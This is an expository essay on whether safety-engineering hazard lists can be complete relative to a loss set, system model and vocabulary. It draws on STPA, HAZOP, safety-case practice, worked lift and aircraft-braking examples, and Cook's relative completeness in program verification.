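# Completeness of hazard lists relative to a loss set, a system model or a level of abstraction

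## Losses, hazards and causes, and why a safety case needs a complete list

In hazard analysis, safety engineers try to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. They analyse aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, railway signalling and software in this way. The main product is a list of hazards, the dangerous conditions the system can get into, usually with their possible causes. Designers add safeguards against the listed hazards, and regulators and operators use the list to decide whether the system may run. A hazard missing from the list gets a safeguard only by chance, so it matters whether the list is complete. Engineers have disagreed for decades about whether anyone can know that it is.

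### Losses, hazards and causes

Some older household gas boilers draw their air from the room and send their exhaust up a flue. If someone in the house dies of carbon monoxide poisoning from such a boiler, the death is a loss, meaning an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Before anyone dies, carbon monoxide has to collect in the rooms. This buildup is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. It may hurt nobody on a summer afternoon with the windows open, but it can kill on a winter night when the windows are shut and the family is asleep.

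A cause is anything below the level of the hazard that can bring it about, whether a failure, a design error, a wrong belief or an interaction between parts that all work. A bird's nest can block the flue, or an installer can fit the wrong part. The owner might tape over an air vent to stop a draught, believing that the vent does nothing. A new extractor fan in the kitchen, working as its maker intended, can lower the air pressure indoors and pull the exhaust back down the flue.

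These definitions of loss and hazard follow Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). They separate hazards from losses because designers control only part of what happens. In their example of a nuclear power plant, engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the position of the nearest city, but they can control the release of radioactive material. Leveson and Thomas also require a hazard to describe the whole system rather than one of its parts. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are therefore causes, whereas two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation is a hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent. An aircraft being in flight is therefore not a hazard, even though it could crash, because aircraft are built to fly.

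A system has far fewer hazards than causes. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to group their system-level hazards if they have more than about seven to ten, and no such figure exists for causes. Claiming to have listed every hazard of the boiler is therefore a much weaker claim than claiming to have listed every cause. The entry "carbon monoxide collects in the rooms" covers the bird's nest, the taped vent and anything else that might produce that state, including causes nobody has thought of yet. But a missing hazard does more damage than a missing cause. If the list leaves out unburnt gas collecting in the kitchen, no amount of care over the flue will make up for the omission.

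Not all engineers use the words this way. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), a guidance note from the Australian regulator of offshore oil and gas safety, defines a hazard more loosely as a situation with the potential to harm human health or safety. At one point it refers to "root causes (or hazards)", as if they were the same. A claim to have found "all hazards" can therefore cover a little or a great deal, depending on how the person making it defines "hazard".

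### Top-down and bottom-up analysis

In top-down analysis, analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then ask which system states could lead to each one and what could produce those states. STPA and fault-tree analysis both work in this direction, with a fault tree starting from a single undesired event. The approach can cover accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded, which was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. In their account, every part worked as designed, but the software took the signals for a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The weakness of top-down analysis is that analysts do not look for the causes of an outcome they failed to name at the start.

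Bottom-up analysis starts from the parts. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail and trace what would follow. For the boiler, they would work through parts such as the burner, thermostat and heat exchanger. The parts list is finite, so they can tell when they have reached the end. But they would miss the extractor fan, which is not on the boiler's parts list and has not failed. Leveson and Thomas trace this gap to an assumption that accidents come from component failures and that components behave the same alone as they do together. They are promoting a rival method, but software gives independent grounds for the concern. Researchers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the French nuclear safety institute IRSN investigated FMEA as a way to find software faults and noted that logic does not wear out as hardware does. The system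 can fail because a fault was there from the start and some combination of inputs and internal conditions triggered it.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from deviations instead of failures. A division of the chemical company ICI developed it in 1963, and the process industries have used it ever since. Ladkin's *Ontological Analysis* (2005) describes the procedure in five steps. The team picks a representation of the system, such as a diagram. It identifies the objects in the representation, and then their attributes. It considers what would happen if the attributes, singly or together, took values beyond what the designers intended, and it records any consequence for safety. Applied to the boiler, the object might be the exhaust gas and the attribute its flow, which could be too weak, absent or reversed. Reversed flow leads to carbon monoxide in the rooms, and a team that asks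 what could reverse it may well think of the fan. However, NOPSEMA rates HAZOP as less suitable for mechanical integrity failures and for outside events such as ship collisions and dropped objects, and warns that a team working section by section may miss hazards that arise between the sections.

### Safety cases and the missing premise

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, connects the spread of safety cases with accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. In Kelly's account, the designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly, although safety standards already existed and people were not wholly ignorant of the dangers. Until then, regulators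 had relied mainly on detailed rules, such as construction codes, and operators claimed safety by complying with them. Under a safety-case regime, the operator has to make the argument for safety and state the use and surroundings it covers, since almost anything, including a house brick in Kelly's example, is dangerous in the wrong use.

Many safety cases argue, roughly, that the system is acceptably safe because every identified hazard is controlled. This argument is invalid as it stands, because the evidence shows control only over the set L of listed hazards, while the conclusion concerns the set H of all hazards the system really has. The argument needs the further premise that no hazard is missing from the list, or H ⊆ L. Good test results for the listed hazards do not establish this premise, because it concerns whether there are hazards not on the list.

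Kelly's worked example of an industrial press's control system shows that the premise is easy to overlook. Its top claim is that the control logic is free of faults. Kelly argues for this in two ways: the system satisfies all its safety requirements, and it avoids "all identified software hazards". One of the supporting claims is that, past a point of no return, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails, with evidence from a fault tree and from tests directed at the hazard. The supporting claims could all be true even if the logic contained a fault leading to a hazard that nobody had identified.

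ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, says that one purpose of a safety case is to document that "all identified risks" are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The Australian offshore regulations that NOPSEMA quoted in 2022 go further and require an assessment identifying all hazards that could cause a major accident event, meaning one that could kill several people.

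An operator can offer mostly indirect evidence that it has met that requirement. NOPSEMA recommends checking the team's qualifications, its knowledge of the facility, the suitability of its methods, the accuracy of its documents and the time it had. These checks give reasons to trust the team, but they do not show that the list is complete. NOPSEMA also cautions against giving much weight to an earlier study that found no hazard, because the earlier team may have worked badly or dismissed a hazard on a false assumption, or the facility may have changed since. Accident records are limited evidence too, because most possible accidents have never happened.

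### The completeness question

Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, named this problem the completeness question: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? The second part is harder, since a careful team may have thought of everything and still be unable to show it. Engineers can sometimes answer a version of the question mathematically, by proving that a formal design fulfils its written requirements. They cannot prove in the same way that the requirements were the right ones, and Ladkin points to studies in which most unwelcome incidents with mission-critical systems involved inadequate requirements. He thinks HAZOP and FMEA cannot answer the completeness question. A HAZOP team, for instance, relies on engineering experience to choose how to represent the system, and everything it finds afterwards depends on that choice.

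One common answer is that completeness is impossible. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reviewed WASH-1400, a 1975 study that had estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The study used fault trees together with event trees, which follow a disturbance forwards through the success or failure of each safeguard. The reviewers judged it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing such trees. They still called the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. Instead of completeness, they sought reasonable assurance that the analysis omits only small contributions to the risk, and they accepted that any such calculation would remain open to doubt and revision. This goal is hard to meet, because an analyst has to know something about the omissions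 to say that they are small.

Bennett (2016), a practising engineer, gave a more practical form of the same answer in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a discussion on a mailing list for system safety engineers. He held that the profession requires only best efforts with current, accepted techniques. He added that there are probably still ways the system can produce a new hazard, however complete the list seems.

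The other common answer, which Ladkin (2016) argued for in the same discussion, is that a hazard list can be complete relative to a stated criterion. He found it odd that people call completeness impossible when hazard analysis teams spend so much time discussing whether they have reached it. He would have the team formulate an objective criterion, show that it has identified every possible hazard under that criterion, and then ask what the criterion fails to cover. The criterion can be a vocabulary. The team lists all the objects in the system, with their properties and relations, and sets out to find every hazard it can express in those terms. If the vocabulary for the boiler has words for gas, air and heat but none for electricity, the list could be complete without mentioning electric shock.

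In support, Ladkin cites a worked example from a book by Leveson. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, used formal analysis to show that the hazard analysis in the example was incomplete. Jan Sanders, using the method that Ladkin favours, then found features that Jackson had not identified. This is decent evidence that the method can find what another analysis missed. It is weaker evidence of completeness, because Jackson's formal analysis also had gaps, which only a further analysis revealed. Ladkin himself claims only that techniques exist that ensure completeness "often, sometimes, occasionally".

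Drew Rae of Griffith University objected to this answer in the same discussion. Rae (2016) said that he had experience but no strong evidence. He granted that the question of completeness inside a model has a definite answer in theory, provided that the analyst has a complete causal model of the system and keeps it accurate. But he argued that the more effort an analyst puts into making a model analysable, the less it looks like the real world, and the greater the chance that the safety problems lie outside the analysis. Ladkin complained that, to his knowledge, neither of his critics had tried his method. Rae answered that the burden of proof was on Ladkin to show that a company using the method is more likely to build a better system.

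Completeness is a pressing question for general-purpose AI because developers publish safety frameworks built on lists of risks, and they have revised those lists. According to *AI safety cases*, a page on the forum LessWrong, a safety case typically identifies potential hazards. A developer who takes the hazards from such a list must assume that none is missing.

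## What it means for a hazard list to be complete relative to something

Ladkin proposes that a hazard list can be complete relative to a stated criterion. This requires a definition of completeness precise enough to check a list against. The analyst must specify in advance the loss set, which contains the losses the analysis is meant to prevent, and the system model, which describes the components, what they can do and how they affect one another.

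### The definition

Call the loss set L and the system model M. (L here means the losses, and no longer the listed hazards as in the argument about safety cases.) A history is a sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, that the system and its surroundings pass through, and the model determines which histories are possible. Each hazard on the list, H₁ to Hₙ, is a condition that a state either meets or does not meet. Then:

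> The list H₁, …, Hₙ is complete relative to L and M if, whenever a loss in L occurs at a time t in a history that M allows, some Hᵢ holds in that history at a time u < t.

A hazard list is complete relative to a loss set and a system model if every route to a loss in the model passes through at least one hazard on the list. A single route that avoids them all, however unlikely, shows that the list is incomplete. The hazard must come strictly before the loss, because otherwise "someone has died" could serve as the hazard for a death.

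The definition requires a listed hazard to occur before the loss, but not to cause it. Suppose a listed hazard occurs harmlessly in January and an unrelated accident kills someone in March. This history is consistent with the list being complete. But if the model also allows the March accident to happen with no listed hazard before it, the list is incomplete. This is why the definition covers every history the model allows, not only those that have happened.

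A complete list can still be too long. In *Formal safety analysis of a radio-based railroad crossing using deductive cause-consequence analysis*, Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn (2005) discuss a condition of nearly the same form for a hazard's causes: whenever the hazard occurs, a listed cause must have occurred before it. They imagine a system with two redundant units that becomes hazardous only if both fail. An analysis that lists each failure as sufficient by itself still meets this condition, because at least one unit has always failed by the time the hazard occurs. To catch the mistake, they also check whether the hazard can occur when only the listed failures happen.

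### A lift with eight states

Suppose an analyst describes a lift only by whether the door is open or closed, whether the car is at a floor or between floors, and whether the car is moving or still. The car door and the landing door count as one door. This description gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The loss set contains two losses: a person at the door falls into the shaft, and the car strikes a person at the door.

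| Door | Position | Motion | Hazardous for a person at the door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | At a floor | Still | No |
| Closed | At a floor | Moving | No |
| Closed | Between floors | Still | No |
| Closed | Between floors | Moving | No |
| Open | At a floor | Still | No |
| Open | At a floor | Moving | Yes |
| Open | Between floors | Still | Yes |
| Open | Between floors | Moving | Yes |

In the model, the lift can pass from any state to any other, but a loss can happen only if, just before it, the door is open and the car is either moving or between floors. The door is open in four of the eight states, and the car is moving or between floors in three of those four. All three are on the list, so a listed hazard precedes the loss in any history that contains one, and the list is complete.

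The analyst could shorten the list to two entries, "door open while the car is moving" and "door open while the car is between floors". Deleting the second would make the list incomplete, because the car could stop between floors with the door closed, and someone could then force the door open, step out and fall. The model allows this history, in which the car never moves with the door open.

The proof takes the restriction on losses for granted. An engineer would have to defend it by examining real lifts.

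### Losses, model and vocabulary

The list can become incomplete even if the lift doesn't change. Suppose the owners add a new loss, in which a passenger stuck in the car dies because help comes too late. In this case, the car is stopped between floors with its door closed. The vocabulary can describe this state, but the state is not on the list because the original losses concerned only people at the door.

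The list also depends on the model. Many lifts have an interlock, a device meant to stop the car from moving while the door is open. If the analyst assumes that the interlock always works, the model excludes every history in which the car moves with the door open. The single entry "door open while the car is between floors" might then seem enough to cover the losses. But if the interlock of a real lift sticks, the car can also start to move at a floor with the door open and strike someone in the doorway, without the listed hazard having occurred.

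Other dangers have no description of their own in the vocabulary. If the cable breaks and the car falls, the three properties are still closed, between floors and moving, the same as in an ordinary ride. A fire can break out in any of the eight states. If an analyst added deaths in a falling car to the loss set, the list would be complete again only if it included the ordinary ride as a hazard, which the owners could prevent only by shutting the lift.

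A coarse vocabulary can even make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose the landing door on the third floor opens by mistake while the car is at the first. Someone can step into an empty shaft, yet in this vocabulary the state is "door open, car at a floor, car still", which is marked as safe in the table.

A hazard list is complete relative to a frame, which consists of the loss set, the system model and the vocabulary. Industrial lists can leave much of this frame unstated. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) describes work with an engineering firm on truck drive trains. One aim was a method that would let engineers rate the "relative completeness of specific analysis steps". The paper prints eight hazards from the firm's list, including unintended acceleration, loss of steering power, electric shock and fire, and eleven driving situations, such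 as refuelling, parking on a slope and approaching a traffic jam. After checking all 88 pairs of hazard and situation, a team would know it had finished. Its analysis would be complete relative to those two lists but would not cover a truck under tow, which is not among the eleven situations.

### Completeness of hazards and completeness of causes

As the boiler example showed, one hazard can cover causes that nobody has thought of, so a hazard list can be complete even if the list of causes is not. Rae, although a critic of Ladkin's method, made a similar point about software that controls part of a larger system. People who know the larger system can ask what the software could conceivably do besides its job. An unexpected interaction between two functions is then another possible cause of a dangerous behaviour already on the list.

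Designers still need to know a hazard's causes to guard against them, and an analyst can try to make the list of causes complete too. At the railway crossing that Ortmeier and colleagues analysed, an approaching train works out its own position and radios the crossing to close its barriers, instead of being detected by signals or sensors along the track. Shortly before the last point at which it could still stop, the train requests confirmation that the crossing is secure, and it brakes if it gets none. The hazard is a train passing while the crossing is not secure. The candidate causes are six component failures, including failed brakes, lost radio contact and an inaccurate odometer.

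Ortmeier and colleagues built a model with roughly 1,100 states, small enough for a program to search. For any set of failures, the program can determine whether the hazard could occur if nothing outside the set failed. Checking the empty set is also useful, because if the hazard can occur when nothing fails, the design itself is at fault. Six failures give 64 sets, and each further failure doubles the number, but the analyst can often skip sets that contain a smaller set already known to be dangerous. Ortmeier and colleagues prove that once the analyst has found all the dangerous sets that contain no smaller dangerous set, preventing one failure from each of them prevents the hazard.

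This guarantee holds only within the model, because the method takes the hazards and possible failures as given. For example, the train relies on a stored record of the crossing's location, but the six failures do not include a wrong entry in that record.

A complete list of causes does not make the list of hazards complete either. The safety goal for the crossing is that a train and a car must never be on it at the same time. If a car stalls on the tracks just before the barriers close, the train can hit it while the crossing counts as secure. Ortmeier and colleagues say they consider only one hazard, so this omission is not an error in their proof. But even a complete list of that hazard's causes would not cover this collision.

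### Completeness within a frame and adequacy of the frame

A proof or an exhaustive search can determine whether a hazard list is complete within its frame, but not whether the frame suits the real system. A safety case depends on both. Rae made the same distinction in the 2016 mailing-list discussion and compared the adequacy of the frame to external validity in research, meaning whether a finding holds outside the conditions of the study.

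Rae had also complained that making a model easier to analyse makes it less like the real world. Martyn Thomas (2016), another contributor to the discussion, replied that a team must at some point be satisfied that it understands what it is trying to do. He granted that nobody can fully formalise how a team reaches that understanding, but argued that writing it down formally afterwards cannot weaken the work and will probably expose oversights. If the team finds something it cannot formalise, it has learned where its knowledge is incomplete.

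Thomas is right about a team that understands its system before formalising it, but Rae's complaint is stronger against a team that leaves things out because they are hard to formalise. The lift was easy to analyse partly because its description did not include a cable.

Ladkin advised satisfying a stated criterion and then asking what that criterion fails to cover, which addresses both questions. He added that any decent method of hazard analysis includes some test of relative completeness, usually an informal one, and that many methods are not decent. In a later message, he said the team should also be able to show its result objectively to third parties such as assessors.

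An assessor could check the eight rows of the lift's table in a few minutes. Asking what the table does not cover would then bring up the cable and the fire, and the team could add a yes-or-no property for each, which would make 32 states to check. The team would also have to revise the loss set and the rules about when losses happen, because adding properties does not by itself identify new dangers.

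A team can know that it has checked all 32 states, but it has no comparable way to know that its answer to Ladkin's final question covers everything those states leave out. To find these omissions, it still depends on experience and imagination, as a HAZOP team does when it chooses a representation of the system.

### The triviality objection

One might object that relative completeness is too easy to achieve to mean anything. The argument runs as follows:

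1. A list is complete relative to a frame if no loss in that frame can occur without a listed hazard coming first.
2. The analyst chooses the frame.
3. For any list, however poor, there is a frame that makes it complete. The analyst can drop every loss that the list fails to cover, or adopt a model in which the awkward histories are impossible.
4. For any frame in which the system starts without a loss, there is a complete list that is useless. "Loss or no loss" is exhaustive by logic alone, and an entry such as "all other scenarios" comes close to it.
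5. Therefore, to say that a list is relatively complete says nothing about safety.

The first four statements are true. In the fourth, the "no loss" half of the entry is enough to satisfy the definition, because the system meets that condition before anything has gone wrong. The conclusion follows if it claims only that the list is complete relative to some frame, which is true of every list, but not if it names the frame. For example, a list containing only "door open while the car is moving" is incomplete relative to the lift's original frame, because it does not cover the fall between floors.

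An analyst could choose a frame to fit the list, so naming the frame is not enough to make a completeness claim informative. A defender of relative completeness can reply that the claim is informative if the analyst fixes the frame independently of the list, the list is specific enough to yield constraints on the design, and events in operation could show the claim to be false.

Independence is meant to stop analysts from adjusting the frame to make the list complete. *Ontological Hazard Analysis*, a chapter on the method that Ladkin favours, describes a road-vehicle security project in which the analysts defined a threat model and obtained their clients' agreement before deriving what they considered a complete set of attacks. But independence cannot mean that the frame never changes, since Ladkin himself advises looking for what it leaves out. A workable rule would let the team enlarge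 the frame and check the list again, but not shrink the frame merely to keep the list complete. Even this rule does not guarantee a good frame, since the owners of a lift could decide in advance, and in good faith, to consider only people at the door.

The requirement that hazards yield constraints excludes "loss or no loss". The designer can derive constraints from the lift's hazards, namely to keep the door closed unless the car is still at a floor, and to keep the car still unless the door is closed. "No loss so far" gives the designer nothing to prevent, and it also fails Leveson and Thomas's requirement that a hazard be a state the designers want to avoid. The entry "the lift is in an unsafe state" is harder to exclude. It yields the constraint to keep the lift out of unsafe states, but the designer can follow it only by already knowing which states those are. The condition must therefore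 also require that people can recognise the hazard without first working out whether it can lead to a loss. An open door on a moving car meets this requirement because a sensor can detect it.

The condition about operation causes the most trouble. Strictly, no accident can refute a correct proof that a list is complete relative to a model. If a lift kills someone at the door in a way the model rules out, the proof is still valid, but the model is wrong. An accident can refute only the larger claim that the list is complete relative to the model and the real lift behaves only as the model allows. The defender should apply the condition to the larger claim because safety cases rely on it.

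Engineers can test a system model without waiting for a death. If the model assumes that the interlock always works, one sighting of a car moving with its door open shows that the model is wrong. Years without such a sighting are weaker evidence that it is right, because the necessary combination of faults may be rare. In an early study, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) investigated the completeness of a risk analysis procedure during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. Taylor held that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate.

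With these amendments, the reply succeeds against the charge of triviality. The engineer still has to show that the frame includes the losses people care about and that the real system stays within the model.

### Cook's relative completeness

Mathematical logic has a related notion called relative completeness. Cook's *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (1978) studied rules for proving that computer programs do what they should. The rules deal with statements written P{A}Q, which mean that if P is true before program A runs, either A never finishes or Q is true afterwards. For example, if x is 3 before a program adds 1 to it, x is 4 afterwards.

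Ideally the rules would prove every true statement of this kind, but no mechanical proof system can do that for programs that calculate with whole numbers. If P is always true and Q is always false, the statement means that A never finishes, whatever its input. A mechanical system can list everything it can prove, so one that proved exactly the true statements could list all the programs that never finish, which no mechanical procedure can do.

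Cook showed that his rules prove every true statement P{A}Q about programs in the small language he studied, given two assumptions. The first is that all the truths expressible in the language of P and Q are available, even though Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no mechanical system can supply all the truths of arithmetic. The second is that this language is expressive, meaning that for any P and any program it has a formula describing exactly the states in which the program can end. The textbook chapter *Completeness of the Hoare rules* describes this approach as separating the incompleteness of the language of P and Q from any inadequacy in the rules for programs.

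Expressiveness is similar to having an adequate vocabulary in hazard analysis. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is not expressive, because it has no formula for some of the sets of numbers that programs produce. Likewise, the lift's three properties cannot describe a broken cable.

However, Cook could prove that ordinary arithmetic is expressive enough for his programs because he had defined exactly what those programs could do. Nobody has a comparable definition of everything a real lift can do, so nobody can prove that a vocabulary is rich enough to describe all its dangers. Another difference is that Cook assumed access to truths, whereas a system model may be false. He did make his proof that his rules never prove a false statement conditional on people agreeing that his model of the programming language is correct. Agreement can settle that because people decide what a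 programming language means, but engineers can all agree on a model of a lift and still be wrong about the interlock.

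## Loss sets and unsafe control actions in STPA

STPA has four steps. In the first two, analysts set most of the frame by naming the losses, listing the hazards and describing the system. In the last two, they search that description for commands that could lead to a hazard, and then for the causes of those commands. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the steps with an aircraft's wheel brakes. A computer called the Brake System Control Unit helps the aircraft slow down after landing or after the crew abandons a takeoff. Its Autobrake function applies the brakes automatically if the crew has armed it. Completeness means something different at each step, and Leveson and Thomas claim a proof of it only at the third.

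### Losses and hazards

The analysts first list the stakeholders, such as users, operators and customers, and ask what each of them values. They then turn each value into a loss. For a stakeholder who values human life, the loss is "loss of life or injury to people", and for an airline that values its fleet, it is damage to the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas also allow losses such as leaked information, a failed mission or dissatisfied customers, and they want the team to write down any loss it has deliberately excluded.

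A loss set is complete when the stakeholders agree that it is, so no test of the aircraft could show that a loss is missing. But the team could have left out a stakeholder. If it never consults the people who live beside the runway, it may analyse the brakes thoroughly and still not treat noise as a loss.

The team then lists the hazards and traces each one to the losses it can lead to. The hazard that matters most for the brakes is "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", which Leveson and Thomas divide into narrower hazards, such as too little deceleration on landing. Tracing shows that each listed hazard can lead to a loss. The list is complete only if every route to a loss passes through a listed hazard, and the procedure never requires the analyst to show this. The team can see from its records when a loss has no hazard linked to it, but if the loss has one hazard,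 the team can't tell from the records whether there is a second route.

An example in a later chapter of the handbook includes death or serious injury to passengers among its losses and lists five hazards: too little thrust for controlled flight, loss of airframe integrity, too little separation from other objects, a similar hazard on the ground, and being unable to take off on schedule. Elsewhere, Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries that malfunctioned in 2013 and produced smoke. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the control system meant to clear the smoke. In flight, smoke could kill a passenger even if the aircraft had enough thrust, an intact airframe and nothing else near it. The printed list ends with "etc.", so the omission is not a mistake, but a team could trace all five hazards correctly and still not notice the smoke.

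For some losses, a team can show by argument that its hazard list covers every way the loss can happen. Two aircraft that start far apart cannot collide without first coming closer than the minimum separation, because the distance between them shrinks continuously. The hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation" therefore precedes every such collision, whatever the cause. Leveson and Thomas add a constraint that if aircraft violate minimum separation, the system must detect the violation and prevent a collision. No comparable argument covers "loss of life". People on an aircraft can die of smoke, lack of oxygen or a blow from a falling suitcase, and no single condition that a designer could act on comes before all of these deaths.

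Leveson and Thomas expect hazard lists to have gaps. They keep the lists short partly so that reviewers can spot what is missing, and they tell analysts that later steps may uncover new hazards. They advise that if an analyst finds a dangerous command that leads to none of the listed hazards, the list may be missing one. This check can catch a missing hazard, but not reliably. Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as a command that leads to a hazard, so analysts who work from the list will mostly look for commands that lead to hazards on it. They will notice an exception only if they recognise the command as dangerous for some other reason.

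### The control structure

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, which is STPA's system model. Controllers send commands down to the processes they control and receive feedback from them. In the braking example, the flight crew sits above the control unit, which sits above the wheel brakes. The crew can arm Autobrake, brake manually or switch the unit off.

Leveson and Thomas derive the arrows in this diagram from responsibilities. The control unit, for instance, is responsible for pulsing the brakes if the wheels skid. To detect a skid, it needs feedback such as the speed of the wheels. A team can check each responsibility in the same way for missing commands or feedback. However, the team derives the responsibilities from the hazards. If a hazard is missing, the responsibility for preventing it may be missing too, along with its commands and feedback, and the diagram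 will still pass the check.

The analysis can still find a scenario despite some mistakes in the diagram. For example, an analyst who draws a command as feedback will not ask in the third step what happens if the command is late, but will reach the same scenario in the fourth step by asking what happens if feedback is late. The team can also start with a single controller, command and process, and add the rest as the design develops.

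Leveson and Thomas acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. Suppose the hydraulic lines for an aircraft's normal and backup brakes run side by side past a wheel, where a burst tyre could cut both. No command or feedback passes between the tyre and the lines, so the diagram has no arrow there to prompt an analyst to consider the burst. The analyst might still list a hydraulic leak as a cause but miss that one event can disable both systems. The omission resembles the missing cable in the lift's vocabulary, except that here it comes from the kind of diagram that STPA prescribes.

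### The four types of unsafe control action

In the third step, the team asks how each command in the control structure could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities.

| Type | Example for Autobrake |
|---|---|
| The controller withholds the command | Autobrake is armed but does not brake after landing |
| The controller gives the command | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
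| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake starts to brake too long after touchdown |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | Autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete" and say that no other category exists. They do not give a proof alongside the claim, but one is easy to reconstruct. It starts with the assumption that what one controller does with one command in one context leads to a hazard.

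1. The controller either gives the command or does not give it.
2. If it does not, the case belongs to the first type.
3. If it does, the command has a strength and a direction, a moment at which it starts and, if it is continuous, a moment at which it ends.
4. If no choice of start and end would have made a command of that strength and direction safe, the case belongs to the second type.
5. Otherwise, some other timing would have been safe. If the command could have started when it did and been safe with a different ending, the case belongs to the fourth type. If no ending could have made that start safe, it belongs to the third.

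The lines cover every case, because the first is a law of logic and the others only subdivide the case in which the controller gives the command. Leveson and Thomas treat strength and direction the same way, placing "too little braking" and "braking on one side" under the second type.

Strictly, two types would be enough, because timing and duration only subdivide the commands that the controller gives. The number four also depends on how the designers define the commands. Leveson and Thomas point out that if Autobrake has separate commands to start and stop braking, releasing the brakes too soon is the same as giving the stop command too early, so the fourth type is unnecessary. The types can also overlap. If Autobrake brakes late, it has also not given the command in the moments before. Neither the number of types nor their overlap affects completeness, which requires only that every case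 fit at least one type.

"Given or withheld" is exhaustive by logic. So is "loss or no loss", but that division is no use to a designer. STPA's four types of unsafe control action are useful because the analyst applies them to a particular command in a particular context, and the designer can act on the result. For example, if braking during a normal takeoff is hazardous, Autobrake must not give the brake command then.

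But the proof covers only one command in one context. To conclude that a list of unsafe control actions is complete, the analyst also needs complete lists of commands and contexts. Leveson and Thomas describe an incident that shows how an analyst could miss a command. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. An analyst who knew only of the pilot's command could have applied all four types to it without considering the software's command to fire a different missile.

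A complete list of unsafe control actions would still not cover every route to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that a hazard can arise without any unsafe control action if something goes wrong after the controller gives the right command. For example, autobrake may command braking at the right moment and the brakes may respond, but the aircraft may not slow down because its wheels are sliding on a wet runway.

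### Enumerating the contexts

Analysts can find contexts by thinking of situations in which a command would be dangerous, but they may overlook some. Thomas developed a more systematic method, which builds the contexts from the controller's process model. A process model is the controller's representation of the system it controls, including, for example, whether the aircraft has landed. The analyst identifies the model's variables, gives each one a set of possible values and lists every combination. The analyst treats these values as facts about the aircraft, not as Autobrake's representation of it, because whether a command is dangerous depends on the aircraft's actual situation.

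A small table for the Brake command could use two variables, one with three values and the other with two.

| What the aircraft is doing | Where it is | Hazardous to brake? | Hazardous not to brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | In the air | Yes | No |
| Landing | On the ground | No | Yes |
| Continuing a takeoff | On the ground | Yes | No |
| Continuing a takeoff | In the air | No | No |
| Abandoning a takeoff | On the ground | No | Yes |
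| Abandoning a takeoff | In the air | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

This gives 3 × 2 = 6 contexts and 12 questions. The first row covers a danger that is easy to forget. If Autobrake brakes before touchdown, the aircraft lands with locked wheels and may burst its tyres. Leveson and Thomas do not include this danger among the six examples for this command in their table, which they label as partial. The analyst can strike out the last row only by assuming that a crew cannot abandon a takeoff after the aircraft leaves the ground.

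The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Five variables with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 contexts for a single command. The analyst has to consider each context with the command given and with it withheld, which makes 486 cases, not counting those about timing. A sixth variable with three values would triple the total.

Rules can shorten the work. If braking is always hazardous when one of the five variables has a certain value, a single rule classifies 81 of the 243 contexts. The tutorial *STPA Primer* includes a chapter on formal tools that covers manual and automated techniques for complex applications.

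A finished table shows that the team has considered every combination of the chosen values, but not that the team chose the right variables or that each variable's values cover everything that can happen. For example, if "landing" includes touchdowns on both dry and icy runways, a single answer may be right for a dry runway and wrong for an icy one.

In 2014, a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes how the operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that they and the designers believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. People who shared the belief would probably not have included "catalyst reacts with ethylbenzene" as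 a variable in a table for the command to add heat, so they could have answered every question in the table and still missed this context.

Leveson proposes recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes that violate them. She suggests that the company at Moerdijk could have checked for changes in the catalyst. This approach directly addresses whether the frame is adequate, but only for assumptions that someone has recognised as assumptions.

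### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the team asks why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one, and why the system might fail to carry out a safe command. Leveson and Thomas call each answer a loss scenario. They warn against listing single factors, such as a broken sensor, because a scenario should explain how several factors combine.

Parts of this step are exhaustive in the same way as the four types. Suppose Autobrake sends the Brake command and the wheels do not respond. The command may not have reached the actuator, the device that carries it out. The actuator may have received the command but not responded, its response may not have reached the brakes, or the brakes may not have reacted to it. For a single path from controller to brakes, these are all the places the command could have been lost.

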